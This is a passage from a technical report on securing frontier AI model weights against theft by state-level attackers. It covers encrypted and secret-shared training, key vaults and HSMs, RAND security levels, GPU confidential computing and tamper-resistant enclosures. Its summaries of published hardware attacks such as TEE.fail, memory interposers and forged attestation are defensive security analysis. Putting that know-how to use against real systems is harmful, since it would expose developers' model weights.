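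Even this easier task is extremely slow under encryption. An H100 can read the model's 16 gigabytes of unencrypted weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds and process 128 unencrypted tokens in not much longer. The encrypted version on one GPU therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as long. At that ratio, a three-month training run would last 2,500 years.

Encrypting the weights as well would require even more computation. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted numbers is the most computationally demanding of the basic operations. Memory would be another obstacle. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B takes 112 terabytes before compression. They reduced this by a factor of more than 100 by exploiting a regular pattern in the way CKKS encodes plaintext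 weights. Encrypted weights look random and lack this pattern, so the saving would disappear. Scaled up in proportion, one copy of the reference model would take up 28 petabytes, about a quarter of all the accelerator memory on the campus.

Researchers have trained only tiny networks with encrypted weights. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) encrypted the weights, gradients, optimizer state and training data of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The method worked with almost no loss of accuracy, reaching 90.35 percent against 90.41 percent without encryption. But the network has about 6,800 weights, and the reference model has about 300 million times as many. Work on language models has mostly protected things other than the weights. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic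 Encryption*, for example, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) encrypted the data and gradients while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, but remote machines did most of the computation using the model's openly available weights.

Secure multiparty computation instead splits each secret number into random-looking shares that add up to the original, and gives one share to each party. The parties can add secret numbers without communicating, but every multiplication requires them to exchange messages. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, take many rounds of messages.

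*SecP-Tuning* (2025) measured the time and network traffic needed to fine-tune every weight of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million parameters, in this way. The two figures do not quite agree, since the test's 3-gigabit network would need at least 20 minutes to carry 970 gigabytes, but they show the order of magnitude. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer resources per step because it keeps only an adapter secret, which is a small set of extra weights added to a public model. Calculations with the public weights need no messages, so a developer who wants to hide the whole model would not get this saving. For running finished models, *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews PUMA, the first system to handle 7 billion parameters, and finds that most other tests stop at models of a few hundred million.

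| Source | Task | Secret weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihara | Train a digit recognizer, homomorphic encryption | All, about 6,800 | 2,967 seconds for ten passes over 4,800 images |
| *SecP-Tuning* | Fine-tune RoBERTa-large, secret shares | All, 355 million | About 10 minutes and 970 GB per step |
| Xie and colleagues | Fine-tune an adapter on RoBERTa-large, secret shares | About 131,000 | 59.6 seconds and 25.9 GB per party per step |
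| *From Models to Services*, on PUMA | Run a 7-billion-parameter model, secret shares | All | About 5 minutes per token |

Secret sharing is also weaker on a single campus, because it protects the weights only if the parties do not combine their shares. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker controls at most one of the two parties, and that a separate supplier of random numbers colludes with neither. If one company ran both parties in neighboring halls, an intruder who got into both could add the shares to recover the weights. The developer would need two sites with separate staff and administrators, and would have to send an enormous amount of traffic between them.

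Better hardware seems unlikely to eliminate the slowdown from encrypted computation soon. Jayashankar and colleagues found that ordinary GPUs already come within a factor of 4.4 of the best designs for specialized encryption chips, so those chips would recover only a small part of a 10,000-fold slowdown. In the talk *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) argues that encrypted computation is scalable despite its heavy computational demands, and tells listeners to be skeptical of anyone who says otherwise, but gives no figures for large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential computing reduces training speed by only about 10 to 13 percent, but the slowdown is small because the accelerator computes on plaintext.

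### Dividing the model so that nobody has all of it

A developer might instead keep a few layers in the vault, with enough accelerators to run them, and run the rest on the cluster outside. An intruder in the data halls would then find only an incomplete model. But the cluster would have to exchange data with the layers in the vault, and an attacker can learn a lot from that exchange.

Xie and colleagues demonstrated the risk on earlier fine-tuning methods that hide an adapter from the owner of the training data but reveal intermediate results. Using the results from a single batch of 32 examples, they built a copy that agreed with the hidden adapter on 99.2 percent of test inputs. The adapter was small and they knew its structure, so recovering a missing block of a frontier model would be much harder. But an intruder in the halls could record the block's inputs and outputs for as long as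 they had access, then train a replacement to imitate it.

Pluralis Research, a company that wants volunteers to train models together over the internet, has proposed a scheme to protect every part of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) starts from pipeline parallelism and gives each participant one stage. A participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage, so the scheme is designed to make stages collected at different times incompatible.

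The participants regularly change the coordinates in which neighboring stages communicate. One stage multiplies its output weights by a random invertible matrix *T*, and the next multiplies its input weights by the inverse, *T*⁻¹. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before. The participants then discard *T*. Someone who has the first stage from Monday and the second from Friday would need the product of all the matrices used in between to make them work together.

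In training tests with three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a change every 100 steps added only 1.6 percent to the training time and left the final error essentially unchanged. Long and colleagues also combined mismatched layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and tried to repair the result with further training, which took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch. All the tests were simulations on a single machine.

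The scheme does not protect a campus against an attacker who controls many machines at once. Long and colleagues assume the attacker's share of the machines is too small to hold every stage at the same time. They estimate the chance of collecting a compatible set over time as roughly (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*, where *T* is now the number of time steps, *p* is the attacker's share of the machines, *R* is the number of replicas and *S* is the number of stages. This chance is tiny only while 3*pR* is well below 1. With the reference campus's 390 replicas, 3*pR* reaches 1 when the attacker controls 0.09 percent of the machines.

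An intruder on the campus could copy every stage of a replica from one row of racks, without relying on chance to collect them. Stages copied at the same moment would fit together because their random matrices cancel. The scheme would still be useful against a slower thief, such as one who copies a different server each week. The matrices would make those copies incompatible even late in the run, when the weights change slowly. However, an attacker who could feed the same text into the model each time might calculate the missing matrix from the stages' outputs. Long and colleagues consider this impractical for a volunteer, but it would be easier for someone who had also broken into the system that supplies the training data.

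### Training across several sites

Low-communication training needs far less data to pass between groups of machines, but in DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group still has its own copy of the model. The groups, called learners, train their copies for *H* steps without exchanging anything. They then average the changes in their weights, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses that average as a gradient to produce the common starting point for the next *H* steps.

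A later version, Streaming DiLoCo (2025), avoids a burst of traffic every *H* steps by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets learners proceed without waiting for each other. A central "syncer" collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, merges the versions and sends back the result. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40 percent with one learner to 86 percent with 16. The real training experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

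If the learners on the reference campus synchronized every 100 steps, each would send and receive 4 terabytes every 2,000 seconds, or 2 gigabytes a second in each direction. That is one percent of the rate needed to stream the weights from a vault at every step. But the traffic is low because each learner keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone between synchronizations, and the syncer keeps a full copy too. A developer who spread one training run over four cities would have four places from which a thief could steal the whole model, and would need to protect each one as strongly as it would protect a single campus.

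Pipeline parallelism across cities would divide the risk better. If each of four sites held a quarter of the layers, a thief who broke into one would get 1 terabyte of weights but not a working model. But the sites would have to exchange activations for every token, and each would still hold a large and valuable part of the model. Splitting the model would also do little to stop a state that recruited an administrator with access to all four sites.

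### Residence, exposure and scale

A method could replace protection of the halls only if it reduced how much of the plaintext weights an intruder could read as they pass through the accelerators. Most of these methods reduce only how much stays on the accelerators between uses.

| Method | Weights resident in the halls | Plaintext weights exposed during a step | Demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
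| Parameter server | A working copy for each group of workers | The whole model | Standard before large language models |
| Offloading | The whole model, mostly in host memory and on drives | The whole model | Tens of terabytes of training state |
| Weight streaming | About one layer at a time | The whole model | 64 wafer-scale computers per job |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | None in plaintext | None | Thousands of weights in training |
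| Secret-shared weights | None in plaintext | None, unless the attacker reaches all parties | Hundreds of millions of weights in fine-tuning |
| Unextractable models | The whole model, divided among participants | The whole model, if the attacker reaches all stages at once | GPT-2 sizes in training, simulated |
| Low-communication training | A full copy per learner | The whole model | About a thousand chips |

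Only the two cryptographic methods prevent exposure, and they are several orders of magnitude too slow for frontier training. Weight streaming is the best practical option for a developer worried about stolen drives, failed parts and old checkpoints, because all the long-lived copies can stay in the vault. It does not protect against someone with live access to the halls, so the accelerators would still need their own state-level protection.

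## What does a vault for stored weights and keys protect?

A storage vault protects the copies of a model that no machine is using, such as old checkpoints, backups, finished models awaiting release and retired models. It does not protect the working copies in the halls during a training run. Once the developer has encrypted the stored files, it can protect petabytes of them by guarding the keys, which it can keep in a few devices that fit in one cabinet.

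### Keys that lock other keys

Developers usually encrypt each checkpoint with its own random 256-bit data key, then encrypt the data keys with a master key. If all the checkpoints shared one key, a thief who got it could read everything. An encrypted data key, called a wrapped key, is useless without the master key, so the developer can store it next to the checkpoint it decrypts.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a small tamper-resistant computer that generates keys, uses them internally and erases them if it detects someone opening the case. To read a checkpoint, a machine sends the checkpoint's wrapped data key to the HSM, which decrypts the key and returns it. The developer can make a checkpoint permanently unreadable by destroying every copy of its data key, without finding and wiping every copy of the file.

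HSMs already protect the private keys of the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. RAND draws on that example in proposing HSM-like devices that would hold the weights themselves. The example is a weaker precedent for a storage vault, because a certificate authority's HSM does all its signing internally and never has to release the private key. An ordinary HSM cannot train a model, so it has to give the data key to an outside machine, and the weights are then only as safe as that machine.

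The cabinet still needs to be guarded against state-level attackers. RAND lists drilling, acid, freezing and laser pulses among the ways to extract secrets from protected hardware, and considers such attacks within reach of skilled state actors. The HSM's manufacturer is another risk. In one of RAND's examples, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and read the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades. A developer could reduce this risk by wrapping each data key twice, using HSMs from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues already require two encryptors from different suppliers on network links between sites.

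### Who can release a key?

Two-person approval prevents anyone from releasing a key or authorizing a copy alone. Thiergart and colleagues emphasize it for operations on protected models and their keys. In their draft, at least one approver of any weight operation must hold the highest clearance. Software can enforce the rule, but an administrator who controls the software may be able to bypass it. RAND warns in particular about "force" options in approval systems and direct access to the underlying files.

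Split knowledge is harder to bypass because no single person has the whole key. In the simplest version, the developer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the master key, and gives each of five custodians a different point on it. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require three custodians, the developer uses a parabola instead. Real systems do the same calculation with a finite set of numbers, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

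Splitting the key also makes it harder to lose. At SL5, RAND calls for no recovery route for keys that protect weights, so a developer that lost its only master key would lose every checkpoint encrypted under it. If any two of five custodians can reconstruct the key, three can lose their shares and the key can still be rebuilt without a separate recovery route.

Human approval would be too slow for routine restarts, because hardware fails at all hours and the accelerators would stand idle until two custodians responded. A practical policy would let the vault release keys automatically to machines that the custodians had already enrolled for a particular run. Two people would still have to approve a new machine, a transfer to another site or the export of a finished model.

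Before each release of the data key, the machine has to prove its identity and software to the vault, a process called attestation. Its hardware records the software that loads at startup and signs the record with a key built into the chip. If the record matches an approved list, the vault encrypts the data key so that only that machine can read it.

### One checkpoint from creation to reload

One replica of the reference model runs on 1,024 accelerators in 256 servers. If it saves its full 32 terabytes of training state, each server handles 125 gigabytes.

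| Stage | What exists outside the vault | Plaintext outside the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The accelerators finish a training step | Weights and training state in every replica | Yes |
| 2. One replica copies its state to host memory | A second complete copy, divided among 256 servers | Yes |
| 3. The servers encrypt their parts | The copy in host memory and the data keys, until the software erases them | Yes |
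| 4. The servers send the files to storage | Encrypted files and wrapped keys in transit, and perhaps on local drives | None from this checkpoint |
| 5. The checkpoint sits in storage | Nothing, or encrypted files if the vault holds only keys | None from this checkpoint |
| 6. The vault releases the data keys to approved servers | Data keys in the servers' memory | Yes, the keys |
| 7. The servers decrypt the files and load the accelerators | Weights in host memory, then in every replica | Yes |

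The copy in host memory at stages 2 and 3 is avoidable in principle. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to encrypt data before exporting it anywhere the host can read, and to decrypt incoming data only internally. The plaintext would then stay in the accelerators at both ends of the process.

The choice of keys affects how much a compromised server reveals. If all 256 servers share one data key, an intruder on any of them can decrypt the whole checkpoint once they have the files. If each server has its own key, the intruder can decrypt only that server's part. The developer can also give the servers a public key that wraps new data keys but cannot unwrap old ones. Once a server has erased its data key, it can still write new checkpoints but can read an old one only if the vault unwraps the key.

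Stage 7 turns one stored file into about 390 working copies. Researchers repeat stages 6 and 7 on other machines when they test a checkpoint, as do engineers when they convert it to 8-bit weights for users. The vault can refuse or record a request for the weights, but it cannot control what the machines do with them afterwards.

### What would an intruder find?

Encrypting the drives in the racks protects the data on any that are later discarded without being wiped, which RAND lists among an attacker's low-risk opportunities. Encryption also makes backups safer. The developer can keep them in an ordinary commercial data center, where an attacker with full control of the storage system could copy or delete the files but not read them.

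The vault best protects a finished model that nobody is running. Once the developer has cleared the model from the cluster, no plaintext copy should exist anywhere, so even a state that controlled every data hall would find none to steal. The vault also lets the developer control new copies from one place, because starting the model at another site would require a key and therefore the custodians' approval.

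The vault does not protect working copies while a run or a service is active. An intruder who controlled one row of racks during training could copy the reference model without contacting the vault. An intruder could also take over an enrolled machine and request keys in its name, because a record made at startup does not reveal a later break-in. The vault could limit the damage by releasing only the latest checkpoint to each run, but a thief would want that checkpoint most. A popular model may serve users continuously from release to retirement, with its working copies exposed throughout.

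### A cabinet of keys or a store of checkpoints

A vault for all checkpoints must be far larger than a vault for keys alone, and its size depends on how often the developer saves. A standard approximation, published by the computer scientist John Young in 1974, puts the best interval between saves at √(2 × *pause* × *time between failures*). If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval is about 11 minutes for a cluster that fails hourly and 54 minutes for one that fails daily. The estimates below assume a checkpoint every 30 minutes for 90 days, or 4,320 checkpoints, each with its own data key.

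| | Keys only | All checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one item | 32 bytes | 32 TB |
| Storage if the developer keeps everything | 138 KB | 138 PB |
| Storage if the developer keeps 100 checkpoints | 3.2 KB | 3.2 PB |
| Average rate into the vault | Negligible | 18 GB/s |
| Rate needed to finish each write in one minute | Negligible | 533 GB/s |
| Rate out of the vault for a five-minute reload | Negligible | 107 GB/s |

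Even with a separate key for each of the 256 servers, all the keys from the run would take only 35 megabytes. The HSMs, a spare set and the machines that check attestations would fit in one cabinet. The checkpoints need far more space, but a hundred of them would fit on 107 hard drives of 30 terabytes, before allowing for redundancy. One 800-gigabit link can carry the data if the servers first save to their own drives and send it on during the next half hour.

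Reloading is harder to reconcile with a secure vault. Restarting a failed run in five minutes would require a connection fast enough to send a 32-terabyte checkpoint out of the vault in that time, and the same connection could carry out the 4 terabytes of weights in under 40 seconds. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, and at that rate one checkpoint would take 53 years. The developer can avoid this conflict by keeping recent encrypted checkpoints beside the cluster and moving only older checkpoints and finished models into the vault.

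If the encryption is sound, it matters little where the encrypted files are. A guarded store helps in case the encryption later fails, because a state that has copied the files can keep them for years and wait for a key to leak or for someone to find a flaw in the HSM. Old checkpoints and finished models rarely need to move quickly, so the developer can guard them in a small room that data can leave only slowly. The key cabinet should come first, because it protects every stored copy at little cost.

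### RAND's advice on copies and access

Following RAND's benchmarks reduces both the number of places that hold weights and the number of people who can access them. Each level adds requirements to those of the levels before it.

| Level | Storage and keys | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of employees, with a log |
| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops; 256-bit encryption; a key management system | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys |
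| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | At most 20 people can make copies, and several must approve each one |
| SL4 | Physically separate setups, with hardware limits on outgoing data | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that hold the weights; no key recovery | Nobody interacts with the system alone |

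At SL3, most authorized users work with the weights through software that never lets them read the file directly. Up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights under a strict output limit, and up to 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, need full access to the weights and would break these rules. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

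RAND's advice to centralize storage applies to more than a storage vault. Even at SL3, the few approved locations can include separate copies for training, research and production. At SL4, a protected setup can be a single device or a whole data center. At SL5, RAND expects the training environment itself to be inside the isolated network. A developer that kept its checkpoints in a vault but trained in ordinary data halls would therefore meet only part of the benchmark. In a separate list of controls, RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, secure backups and a central inventory of models in production.

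### What have developers said?

A California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with that law, lists encryption at rest and in transit, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. These measures match stages 4 and 5 of the checkpoint's life and add some control over stage 6. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that in 2024 OpenAI proposed protecting the last stage with accelerators that can prove their identity and weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. At the time, the company used more conventional measures, keeping credentials and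 other secrets in key management services and restricting outgoing traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave more detail in a 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also restricts where it stores weights and limits the flow of data out of the environments that hold them. It says it may eventually have to confine weights to networks with no outside connection. The standard does not cover nation-state attackers, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. These measures are good practice against criminals, but they are not evidence that a vault could withstand an attack by a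 state.

A vault also has to serve machines in many places. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with all three major US cloud providers and was training and running models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. One key vault could control releases to all of those sites, but each site would still have plaintext weights in its accelerators. Anthropic requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including approval for each model deployment.

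### Is a vault worth building if plaintext exists elsewhere?

A vault for stored checkpoints adds little protection during a training run, when the same weights also sit in hundreds of racks next door. A thief who can reach the racks doesn't need the stored copies, and would prefer the current weights to last week's.

The vault still reduces the number of places where a thief could steal the weights. Extra copies in one hall add little risk because they share the same guards, but an unencrypted backup in another city is a separate target with its own staff, locks and discarded drives. If the backups are encrypted and the key is guarded, the developer has to defend only the vault and the sites where the model is running.

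The vault also shortens the time during which a theft is possible. Suppose a model trains for three months and then goes unused for nine, perhaps because the developer considers it too dangerous to release. The vault ends the exposure after three months instead of leaving a readable copy in place all year, so a spy who gains access to the halls in the sixth month is too late. This matters because state operations can take years to prepare. A model that goes straight from training into service gets almost none of this benefit until the developer retires the model.

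## Can encryption and tamper protection shrink the boundary to the accelerator?

A vault cannot protect weights while an accelerator is using them. If the plaintext weights existed only inside the chip, and nobody could open the chip without destroying its contents, the rest of the campus would hold only encrypted data. As far as theft is concerned, the developer could then keep the halls in an ordinary commercial building. Accelerators on sale in 2026 already do much of the encryption, but they do not withstand an attacker who can spend time alone with the machine, the kind of attacker state-level guards are meant to stop.

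### How weights would reach a sealed chip

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues list what an accelerator would need to receive, use and return weights safely. First, the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. This key is part of the chip's root of trust, the small piece of hardware that every later check depends on. At startup, the chip accepts only firmware (its lowest-level software) that the manufacturer has signed. It can then produce the attestation report that the vault requires before releasing a key. Accelerators also have to check each other's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the servers they sit in.

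Encrypted weights arrive through memory that the server can read, so the accelerator must cut off the server's access to that memory before decrypting the weights. It must finish encrypting outgoing weights before it restores access. The draft requires the accelerator to control this sequence itself, so that a hacker with full administrator rights on the server would still see only encrypted data. The hardware also has to encrypt the links between accelerators, which carry weights, gradients and activations throughout training.

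Code is harder to control. An attacker who could run any program on the accelerator could make it send out the weights, so the accelerator must run only programs that the developer has signed. Even then, a compromised server could call approved operations in an unintended order. For example, it could multiply the weights by a matrix that leaves them unchanged and return the result as ordinary output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest two possible defenses. The firmware could check the sequence of tasks as well as each task, as it does in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, a developer could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that those cannot leak data. Their draft leaves open whether either approach would work for training.

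The accelerator also needs tamper protection wherever it holds plaintext, including the computing circuits and their memory. Sensors would detect an attempt to open the accelerator, which would then erase its secrets before the attacker could read them.

### What current accelerators do

In NVIDIA's version of this design, the server's main processor, an Intel or AMD CPU, creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and hides from the operating system underneath. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU and then sends it work. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of the design, the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks the CPU's protection can therefore undermine the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues make the same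 criticism of Blackwell, NVIDIA's 2024 generation, because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU.

Each generation in the table has protected more of the traffic between GPUs than the last. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the first two, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the third, which is now in full production.

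| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Described as protected |
| Direct links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Described as protected |
| High-bandwidth memory | Unencrypted | Sources differ | Described as protected |

The GPU's memory matters because it holds the working copy of the weights. NVIDIA did not encrypt Hopper's memory because it sits in the same package as the GPU, out of reach of common probing equipment. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell added memory encryption, but Nertney and Mandakolathur do not clearly confirm it. They mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but they are describing both generations, including Hopper, whose memory is unencrypted. Elsewhere they describe protected regions that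 the server cannot access. This separate safeguard would stop a hacked operating system but not someone who opened the package and read the memory directly. A developer planning against a state should assume that the weights in Blackwell's memory are in plaintext until NVIDIA confirms that the memory is encrypted.

Other companies offer parts of the same design. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. The report lists hardware that developers can use today, including AMD's MI300 accelerators, combined with AMD's confidential virtual machines, and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium. *Part II* of a report on hardware for verifying AI development (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that Nitro uses the network card as a security boundary between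 virtual machines. Google rents out NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in confidential mode, but that doesn't show how it protects weights on its own TPUs.

Most of this work concerns running finished models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into production, but Gekker and colleagues treat secure pre-training as something engineers still have to design.

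### What encryption costs during training

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a 10 to 13 percent slowdown in training, all of it from encrypting traffic between the eight GPUs of a single server. A 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95. With 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24 percent because communication took up a larger share of each step. For running finished models, the slowdown was 1 to 3 percent with carefully tuned software but 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

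If the training figure held across the reference campus, encryption would lose the output of about 40,000 of its 396,000 accelerators. A tenth of a campus like New Carlisle is worth about $4 billion, which could buy a developer a great deal of physical security.

The test did not cover traffic between servers. In confidential mode, a Blackwell GPU on the tested system cannot exchange data directly with the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU over an encrypted channel. That channel carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, a fifth of the 50 assumed earlier for links between servers. The effect of this lower bandwidth depends on how the developer divides the model. The estimates below use the reference model, with 1,024 accelerators per replica for the first two rows.

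| Transfer | Data per accelerator | Time at 50 GB/s | Time at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange between replicas | About 8 GB each way | 0.16 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Full checkpoint | 31 GB | 0.6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Weights for one pass under full sharding | 4 TB | 80 seconds | 400 seconds |

A developer could tolerate the slower gradient exchange in a 20-second training step. Full sharding across the whole campus, already impractical, would be ruled out. Expert parallelism between servers would slow down because it sends each token's data back and forth.

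Newer hardware should remove much of this bottleneck. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU and a network card exchange encrypted data without routing it through the CPU's memory. The CPU and both devices have to support it, and the tested system did not. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA has built network cards that encrypt traffic between GPUs at what it calls near-native speed.

However, a network card that encrypts data first receives it unencrypted, so the developer must trust the card as well as the GPU. NVIDIA describes the protected unit as a single security domain that covers the rack's GPUs, CPUs and interconnects. This expands the boundary from a few square centimeters of silicon to a whole rack, with many more components that an attacker could target.

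### Attacks published since 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that confidential computing depends on. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory modules and their sockets, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Current server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values and use them to work out secrets. The equipment cost less than $1,000, the budget RAND assigns to a hobbyist.

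The researchers recovered keys that Intel CPUs use for attestation, so they could forge reports. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on the CPU. A vault that accepted a forged report could send a checkpoint's key to a machine with no protection. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from CPUs that it has installed and enrolled itself. A key extracted from a server elsewhere would then be useless. The attacker would have to reach an enrolled machine inside the hall, so security would again depend on the guards.

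Related attacks came out before and after *TEE.fail*:

| Attack | Access needed | What failed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, to servers with older DDR4 memory | Secrecy of encrypted CPU memory | An interposer |
| *TEE.fail* (2025) | Physical, to servers with current DDR5 memory | Secrecy of CPU memory; CPU and GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Software only | Root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan CPUs | None |

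The last attack needed no physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, an older generation, and extracted the secret seed used to derive the key that identifies each chip in attestation. A remote hacker could therefore undermine the proof that a machine of that generation is genuine.

The CPU makers do not plan to fix the physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside its product's scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive, according to The Hacker News (2025),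 and a proper fix requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the repeating encryption, and notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write.

The SL5 draft's statement that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is therefore accurate for AMD and Intel but slightly too strong for NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks", and one of their stated goals is to stop interposers on memory from leaking data. *TEE.fail* used such an interposer. NVIDIA had promised protection that depended on another company's processor, whose maker had never offered that protection.

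The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used *TEE.fail* outside the laboratory, but that is weak reassurance about states, whose best operations rarely become public. The attacks broke the CPUs that attest to the GPU, but did not read weights directly from the GPU's memory. Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's Vera CPUs instead of Intel's or AMD's, so these results do not show that the newest racks have the same flaw. An accelerator that controlled its own isolation, as the SL5 draft requires, would avoid this class of attacks, but it would still need to withstand someone opening it.

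### Enclosures built to resist physical attack

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, so that developers can prove how they are using their accelerators without revealing their research, for instance under an international treaty. A trusted processor checks the work, and a "Secure Enclosure" protects the hardware from tampering. The same kind of enclosure could protect weights from theft.

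A tamper-protected enclosure could surround one chip, one circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a rack. Petrie and Aarne mention a whole data center as the extreme case, which would amount to whole-campus hardening. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to attack and exposes fewer accelerators in a single break-in. A larger one is quicker to design because it does not have to fit closely around a particular chip.

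A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that someone has opened it, which is useful for inspections but too late to stop a theft. A tamper-responsive enclosure contains a fine conductive mesh or other sensors, with a battery to keep them working when the power is off, and reacts as soon as a reading changes. An enclosure can also derive its secret key from the physical properties of its walls, so that damaging them destroys the key. Recreating that key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a designer would probably combine this method with active sensors.

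How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on its purpose. One that helps enforce a treaty might have to disable the accelerator permanently, for example with a voltage surge, while one that keeps weights secret only has to erase the data and keys and raise an alarm.

Enclosures like this exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, made by IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the protective layer sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, coolant or heat has to cross the boundary without giving an attacker a way in.

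Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. This weakness matters more for theft than for treaties. A government cheating on a treaty would have to tamper with a large number of accelerators without being noticed, but one stealing the reference model would need to defeat only enough enclosures to assemble a single copy.

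The number of enclosures a thief would have to defeat depends on the training layout. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and the developer used tensor, pipeline and expert splits, the thief would have to defeat about 1,000 enclosures while they were running. With rack-sized enclosures, 15 would be enough. With full sharding, in which all the weights can pass through one accelerator, a single enclosure might be enough. A rack that generates text for reinforcement learning could hold four complete 8-bit copies of the weights. A thief who extracted one identity key might also be able to pose as a replacement machine and request the weights from a healthy replica.

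FlexHEG is compatible with training in principle, since the enclosure would contain ordinary accelerators. In one version, all data enters and leaves through a modified network card inside the enclosure, and the card encrypts outgoing data. The obstacle is how long deployment would take. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for deployment by 2027, but they estimate that a design built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace existing accelerators in frontier development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that replacement would happen between 2030 and 2034, after the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029. Enclosures fitted to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but they might be easier for an attacker to separate from the hardware.

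### The secure weight module

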